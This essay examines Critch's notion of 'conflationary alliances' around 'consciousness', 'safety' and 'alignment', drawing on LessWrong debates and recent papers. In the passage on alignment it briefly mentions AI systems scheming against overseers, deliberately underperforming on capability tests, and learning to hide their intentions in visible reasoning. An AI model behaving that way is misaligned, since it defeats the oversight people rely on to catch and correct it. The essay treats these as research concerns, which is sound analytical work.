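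Psychologists can also study what people care about without using the word "consciousness". They often divide the mind into experience and agency. Experience is the ability to feel things such as pleasure and pain. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* describes agency as the ability to reason and act, including memory, planning and self-control. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 26 entities, 14 of them AIs, on both. The more experience people saw in an entity, the more they regarded it as a moral patient. Agency predicted how far they saw it as a moral agent, something that can act rightly or wrongly. Pleasure and pain are therefore a better guide to public concern than most of the answers on Critch's list.

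### How "it's a mystery" ends an argument

In one of Critch's invented dialogues, Alice is eating a pork chop when Bob objects that pigs are conscious beings capable of suffering. Alice answers that consciousness is mysterious, that there is no scientific consensus on what it is, and that she believes it is unique to humans, and then she continues eating.

Bob has said that pigs are conscious and can suffer, but Alice has answered only the part about consciousness. If he had mentioned only suffering, she would have had to claim that pain is a mystery unique to humans, which sounds much less reasonable. Her answer is also inconsistent, because if nobody knows what consciousness is, she has little basis for saying that pigs lack it. But she doesn't need a good argument, because she can finish her meal as long as the question stays open.

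But she could do this with a clear word too. A cook about to boil a lobster can say that nobody knows whether lobsters feel pain, and everyone will understand what "pain" means. The cook is taking advantage of uncertainty about a fact, and Alice may be doing the same.

Alice and Bob are not allies either, since Bob appeals to consciousness to include pigs and Alice appeals to it to exclude them. In *LLM chatbots have half of the kinds of consciousness*, Critch describes an alliance around the claim that only humans are conscious or can be known to be. That coalition is different from one that wants to protect every conscious being, so evidence that vagueness helps Alice's side doesn't show that it holds Bob's together.

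One LessWrong commenter blamed the speakers in these dialogues, arguing that people who want to dodge a question will find a way, and people who want to engage honestly will sharpen their definitions. The shared word had at least started a conversation in which Bob could explain what he meant. Alice could have found another excuse, perhaps that the pig was already dead, but a clear definition would have ruled out the one that sounded scientific.

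The dialogue between Eric and Faye suggests a more plausible reason people might avoid clarifying what "consciousness" means, which is that questioning the word can put their own standing in doubt. Eric worries that people are enslaving conscious AI systems. Faye eventually says that we know humans are conscious, adds that she certainly is, and asks whether he is. Eric quickly says yes because he feels insecure about whether others will believe him.

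Eric is also invented, though, and recordings of real conversations would be better evidence. Even Raemon, who found this half of the post unpersuasive, thought an alliance around consciousness fairly likely to exist. If Critch is right, people should call consciousness a mystery more often when defending the special status of humans than when discussing anaesthesia.

### A shared thing that nobody understands yet

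Another commenter proposed that people agree that consciousness matters because they have the same thing in mind, and put off defining it because they don't yet understand it well enough. Seventeenth-century port officials could agree to quarantine a ship with plague aboard even if some blamed bad air and others blamed God. Making them define plague first would have delayed the quarantine and probably produced a wrong definition.

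Critch and this commenter both expect people today to talk vaguely about consciousness and widely agree that it matters, but they should expect different reactions if scientists worked out how the brain produces pleasure and pain. If people are all referring to the same thing, most would accept that the discovery explains what they had meant. If people belong to a conflationary alliance, those who had meant introspection would lose interest in protecting creatures that feel but cannot introspect.

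Researchers could test this before the discovery by describing one creature that suffers but cannot introspect and another that introspects but cannot suffer, then asking people which deserves protection. If people chose the creature that fit their own definition of consciousness, that would support Critch's account. If people with different definitions mostly chose the same creature, they would share a concern that did not come from the word's ambiguity.

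Critch thinks the ambiguity also explains the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why brain activity comes with any felt experience. Replying to critics of his post, he called it the problem of "resolving a linguistic dispute disguised as an ontological one", meaning a dispute about words that looks like one about what exists. In his view, people agree that consciousness is valuable but have different processes in mind, so they cannot agree on its nature and conclude that it must be deeply mysterious.

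Several commenters objected that the hard problem remains after people have settled on a meaning. Two neuroscientists could agree on which process they mean by "pain" and still wonder why it hurts, if an unfeeling machine could avoid injury just as well. They could wonder this without thinking that consciousness is valuable. One commenter dismissed the hard problem, comparing it to asking why there is something rather than nothing, which also has no answer. But that reason for dropping the question would apply even if everyone meant the same thing by "consciousness".

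Critch takes a more modest position in his 2024 follow-up. He treats ambiguity as one source of difficulty and says there are several hard problems about the various things people call consciousness.

### Critch's replacement phrases

When a conversation turns into a debate about consciousness, Critch asks people to talk about "intrinsically valued cognition" or "formidable intelligence" instead.

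Reading "consciousness" as "formidable intelligence" is useful when people are worried about danger. In the third dialogue, Charlie is scared that AI might become conscious, and Dana reassures him that scientists cannot build something so mysterious. If Charlie is afraid of machines that can outwit people, it doesn't matter whether they feel anything, and Dana's answer should not reassure him. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, however, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it.

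"Intrinsically valued cognition" is much less helpful. It is valuable by definition, so everyone can agree that it matters while still thinking of a different process. "Cognition" also suggests thinking, so someone worried about animals in pain may wonder whether pain counts. The phrase does at least prompt readers to ask who is doing the valuing.

In the follow-up, Critch suggests asking which kinds of mental processes we should protect or treat as intrinsically morally significant. This is a better replacement because people have to name the processes. Bob could say that he cares about pain, and Alice would have to say whether she does. But anyone who answers "every kind of felt experience" will need a short name for it, and the usual one is "consciousness".

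## How the idea has been applied to "alignment", "safety" and other words

Critch has argued his case at length only for "consciousness". In the 2023 post he also named "fairness", "justice", "alignment" and "safety" as words that people may heavily conflate when they talk about AI, but said he didn't want to debate them there. In *Conflationary Alliances* he repeated the suggestion for "safety" and "alignment" and added "interpretability", the study of what happens inside AI systems.

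Critch promised to return to the subject. He planned to write about what conflationary alliances mean for the future of AI and AI policy, and to argue that LessWrong is itself somewhat conflationary. He posted nine items on LessWrong between July 2023 and March 2026, none with a title about fairness, justice or LessWrong's own vagueness. He partly kept the promise about AI with two of them, the chatbot follow-up and *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (14 June 2024), which applies the idea to AI safety.

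### Recruiting people to "safety"

In the 2024 post, Critch addresses researchers who hope to find a technical specialism that is certain to help humanity, so that they needn't worry about company ethics or geopolitics. He argues that no specialism, including technical AI safety, is certain to help, because whether an advance helps depends on who uses it and for what. For example, a method that makes AI systems follow their users' intentions more reliably is progress in technical safety. But companies will use it almost at once to ship products faster, and a user can ask the obedient system to help build a dangerous one. The method may therefore not make humanity's survival, or "existential safety", any more likely.

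Critch thinks alliances make this confusion harder to avoid. He writes that people who want a large alliance often recruit others by persuading them to conflate things they care about, and he tells readers to expect this with "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety". The 2023 post allowed for alliances that grow with nobody in charge, whereas this post describes people building them by persuading others. Critch doesn't name any alliance, recruiter or slogan. He says this post's main claims come from about fifteen years of watching debates about existential risk, and he isn't confident he can convince readers of them.

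Job advertisements could provide evidence. Suppose an AI company advertised two jobs with identical duties, one in "safety" and the other in "getting our products to follow instructions". Critch should expect the first advertisement to attract people who want to prevent human extinction, and the second to put many of them off.

"Safety" would be ambiguous even if nobody used it to recruit people. One commenter complained that junior researchers use "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably, and thought the name of the main AI safety forum, the Alignment Forum, didn't help. Someone replied that people who work on any kind of danger from AI will naturally call their field AI safety. A researcher who studies biased policing software has as good a claim to the word as one who studies extinction.

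Another commenter doubted that Critch had found a logical error in anyone's thinking. If an obedient AI destroyed the world on someone's orders, the commenter would say that alignment had succeeded and things had gone wrong anyway. A person who thinks disobedient machines are a much bigger danger than malicious users can sensibly work on obedience and expect it to help. That person is making a bet about how technical safety affects existential safety, not confusing the two.

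### Three meanings of "alignment"

The most detailed work on any of these words concerns "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, start from the word's grammar. Something is always aligned with something else, so anyone who talks about AI alignment has to say what they want to align and with what. Jha and colleagues describe three common answers.

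| Meaning | What people want to align | What they want to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | AI behaviour that they can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The outcomes that very capable future systems pursue | Outcomes that don't include an AI takeover |

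A video site's recommender that keeps people clicking is aligned in the first sense, because it does what its designers wanted, but it is misaligned in the second if it also leaves viewers addicted or polarised. The third sense is the oldest. Researchers worried about highly advanced future systems began using the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016, and other academics and companies picked it up over the next few years. On Critch's account, we would expect a word to gain meanings as it gains users, but we would expect the same if the word had simply become fashionable.

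The paper's main example of conflict is hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with apparent confidence. A chatbot that hallucinates less does its job better and spreads less misinformation, so people who care about task reliability or social judiciousness should welcome the improvement. People who fear a takeover may not, because the improvement also makes the system more competent. If a system with a better grasp of its own situation had bad aims, it could scheme more effectively against its overseers or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

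This conflict is so far only a possibility. Jha and colleagues list it as an open question how much the methods that reduce hallucinations also increase abilities useful for scheming. Another of their examples is better supported and draws on work at OpenAI in 2025. Developers can train a model so that its written reasoning contains nothing that would offend or alarm a user. The visible reasoning then looks better, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

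One of the three objections Jha and colleagues answer is that a single concept of alignment covers all these concerns. They reply that if a measure advances one aim and sets back another, no single ideal can unite the two, just as nothing can be both red all over and green all over. This reply is too quick, because a single ideal can have parts that conflict. When a drug strengthens a patient's bones but strains the heart, doctors weigh one part of health against another without concluding that there are two incompatible ideals of health. Somebody could think of alignment in the same way.

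A more modest objection is that the aims rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues concede that some projects serve several of the aims. For example, filtering a model's training data may help against both takeover and social harm without making the model much less useful. But even a shared project can go wrong if people don't say what they want from it. An official worried about racial bias may order an audit and get a test of whether the model can copy itself. Jha and colleagues have found no published argument that the three aims are broadly compatible, but they don't count how often the aims conflict.

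The last objection is that the paper should have supported its case with surveys, interviews or citation counts. The paper replies that researchers must distinguish the meanings before measuring anything about them. That is reasonable for a paper about concepts, but it leaves open how many people hold each meaning and whether they know that others mean something different.

### Does a coalition depend on the word?

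Jha and colleagues make a good case that "alignment" is ambiguous and that its users sometimes want incompatible things. A conflationary alliance also needs a coalition that would shrink if its members said which meaning they had in mind. The paper contains no evidence of such a coalition, though Jha and colleagues weren't looking for any.

Some of what they report counts against a single large alliance. They cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that researchers in AI ethics (mostly about social judiciousness) and AI safety (mostly about takeover) tend to cite their own side. Some AI ethics researchers openly complain that speculative risks distract from concrete harms. The two groups are rivals who know they disagree, like the supporters in Gallie's imaginary sport.

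It is also unclear whether people who use "alignment" in different senses disagree about values. Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, and infer that researchers who prefer another kind of alignment must think a takeover unlikely. That inference is too strong, since some may care more about people whom AI is already harming. But if it is even roughly right, a campaign that replaced "alignment" with "preventing an AI takeover" would lose supporters mainly because they doubted the danger, whereas in Critch's account people leave because they don't value what the precise word refers to.

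An alliance seems more likely among people who have to endorse alignment without working on it, such as legislators and funders. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", and its passages on auditing don't distinguish the three meanings. A legislator worried about discrimination and another worried about runaway machines could both vote for this wording. Only the drafting records or the legislators could show whether a more precise text would have changed either vote.

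The people who use "alignment" most seem happy to argue about what it means rather than resist clarifying it. Roko, a LessWrong user, proposed splitting the term into "aimability" and "goalcraft" in *AI Alignment is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*. Aimability means getting AI systems to do what their creator, owner or user intends, whether good or bad. Goalcraft means choosing goals for them that lead to the best outcomes. A dictator whose AI carries out his orders has solved the aimability problem but made the goalcraft problem worse. Roko adds that almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability.

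If a conflationary alliance depended on "alignment", its members should try to suppress a remark like this, because it tells everyone who came for goalcraft that they are supporting something else. Instead, several readers built on it. One suggested "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment as a better division. Another thought the two goals conflict, because a system is easier to aim if it knows nothing beyond its task, while a system with good goals has to know a great deal about the world. A third argued that research on aimability could bring catastrophe closer, since an AI whose goals keep drifting can't complete a takeover, and complained that using the word "alignment" for two things hides this risk.

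One participant in a related discussion defended a broad use of the word, partly for historical reasons and partly because a broad word would remind AI companies that their duties go beyond making AI do what people want. This is a kind of resistance to disambiguation, but it doesn't rely on confusion, because the participant explained the reasons in public. The participant also conceded having lost the argument.

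LessWrong is an odd place to look for resistance, since its users like arguing about definitions. A company's press office would be a harder test. Jha and colleagues still had reason to make a similar complaint in 2026, after Roko's post. Critch could attribute this to inertia, which he counts as a form of resistance. But people also keep using ambiguous words out of habit when no coalition is at stake, so inertia alone can't distinguish a conflationary alliance from ordinary confusion. Better evidence would be a joint statement whose organisers replaced a precise phrase with a vague one because signatories threatened to leave.

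### Stretching the idea

In LessWrong's review of which 2023 posts had lasted, Charbel-Raphaël called Critch's idea "almost indispensable" for conceptual work in AI safety. Charbel-Raphaël applied it to safety, alignment, pain, intelligence, interpretability and situational awareness (roughly, an AI system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it). The main example is that the idea helps people distinguish consciousness from situational awareness. That distinction is worth making, but Minsky's idea of a "suitcase" word would help just as much, because people can make the distinction without supposing that a coalition depends on the confusion.

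The other reviewer voted against the post, calling it an "anti-example" of the kind of study the site should have, because its method couldn't support its conclusion. This reviewer still found the concept valuable and thought it likely, even without the interviews, that something like a conflationary alliance exists around consciousness. Both reviewers wanted to keep the concept, but neither described a coalition that had gained or lost members because of a word.

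Without that requirement, the concept covers too much. One commenter on the original post recalled that Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. The commenter remarked that one could call "molecule" a conflationary alliance term between chemistry and physics. But neither science depends on the word for its supporters, and most scientists use it without trouble.

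Another commenter's example, "boundaries", comes closer. "You crossed my boundaries" may mean that someone interfered with the speaker's body or mind, for instance by artificially stimulating their brain's pleasure centres against their will, or only that someone went against the speaker's wishes. The commenter thinks the first is much worse, and that people with the second complaint gain from sharing its name. A man who tells his flatmate that she crossed his boundaries by inviting friends to dinner will probably get a quicker apology than if he says he would have preferred a quiet evening.

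This man would lose some sympathy if he were precise, which is the kind of loss Critch's account requires. But he is one person in a quarrel, and the example describes an alliance only if people with both kinds of complaint support each other. Someone else objected that the two kinds of complaint tend to merge, because people can change what they treat as a boundary.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, applied the idea to critics in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), which explains why he banned a prominent commenter for three years. He feared the site might come to resemble forums where people gather to sneer. On his account, a skilled sneerer never says what is wrong with the target. Readers fill in whatever they dislike about it, so the group appears to agree without sharing a view. If someone asks what the complaint is, the sneerer deflects or retreats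 into irony.

That includes the resistance to clarity that is hard to find with "alignment". Habryka also suggests that it could last because sneerers aren't trying to build or trade anything together, so they never need to find out whether they agree.

Still, this is a looser use of the term, because the sneerers share a target and a tone but no word for something they value. Their alliance might also survive if they clarified their objections, since a person who dislikes a website for its politics can enjoy hearing that someone else dislikes its prose. Habryka offers the account as his own sense of the sociology, and he was describing hostile critics of his own community while defending a contested decision. A fair test would have someone else ask a sample of sneerers what they object to and see how many answer.

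### What precision can cost

Most of these writers want people to be clearer. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry about the harm clarity can do, particularly when it comes from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one meaning for a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the arguments through which people would normally work out what it means. One possible result is "coalition fracture", in which the model fixes the meaning of a word whose ambiguity had allowed people to co-operate.

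Their first example is the protest slogan "we are the 99%", which is vague enough that people angry about debt, housing, wages or the political power of the rich could all chant it. Their second is diplomacy, where negotiators deliberately leave a clause ambiguous so that states with different interests can sign it. If a system then makes the shared term concrete, the parties may discover that they meant different things by it and may stop co-operating.

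The diplomats and the protesters differ in what they already know. Diplomats who draft an open clause know that it is open, so they would learn nothing about one another by fixing its meaning, but they would have to settle a dispute they had agreed to postpone. The protesters are closer to a conflationary alliance, since some of them may never have wondered what the others meant by the chant. Even so, protesters who want both higher wages and debt relief would have no reason to leave if the chant's meaning were made clear.

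Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as "conceptual and diagnostic". They support their claims about coalition fracture with argument and analogy, and don't document a coalition that broke up because a model defined its slogan. The closest they come is an argument by Coyle and Weller about machine learning in fields such as criminal justice. Policymakers can support a programme while remaining vague about whether it should cut crime, prison numbers or costs, but a machine-learning system needs an explicit objective. Writing one down makes the trade-offs visible and consensus harder to maintain. This mechanism is plausible, but it isn't specific to chatbots. It could also benefit anyone who stood to lose from a trade-off that nobody had mentioned.

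Language models might help conflationary alliances survive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn separately that models can interpret the same word differently for different users. If one person asks a model what "equality" requires and is told it means equal opportunity, while another is told it means equal outcomes, both may keep campaigning for equality, believing they agree.

Shared words are not always worth protecting. AI researchers use "interpretability" and "bias" in several partly incompatible senses. This slows research by making it hard to know whether two studies are about the same thing or whether one supports the other.

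As a remedy, Gur-Arieh and colleagues want systems that point out ambiguity and preserve it. For example, a chatbot could answer a question about the 99% by listing the main grievances without choosing between them. This would suit a coalition whose members know they differ and have decided to work together anyway, and it resembles Critch's practice of acknowledging that people mean different things by the same word. It would not help an alliance that depends on its members not knowing they differ, because the list would reveal their differences.
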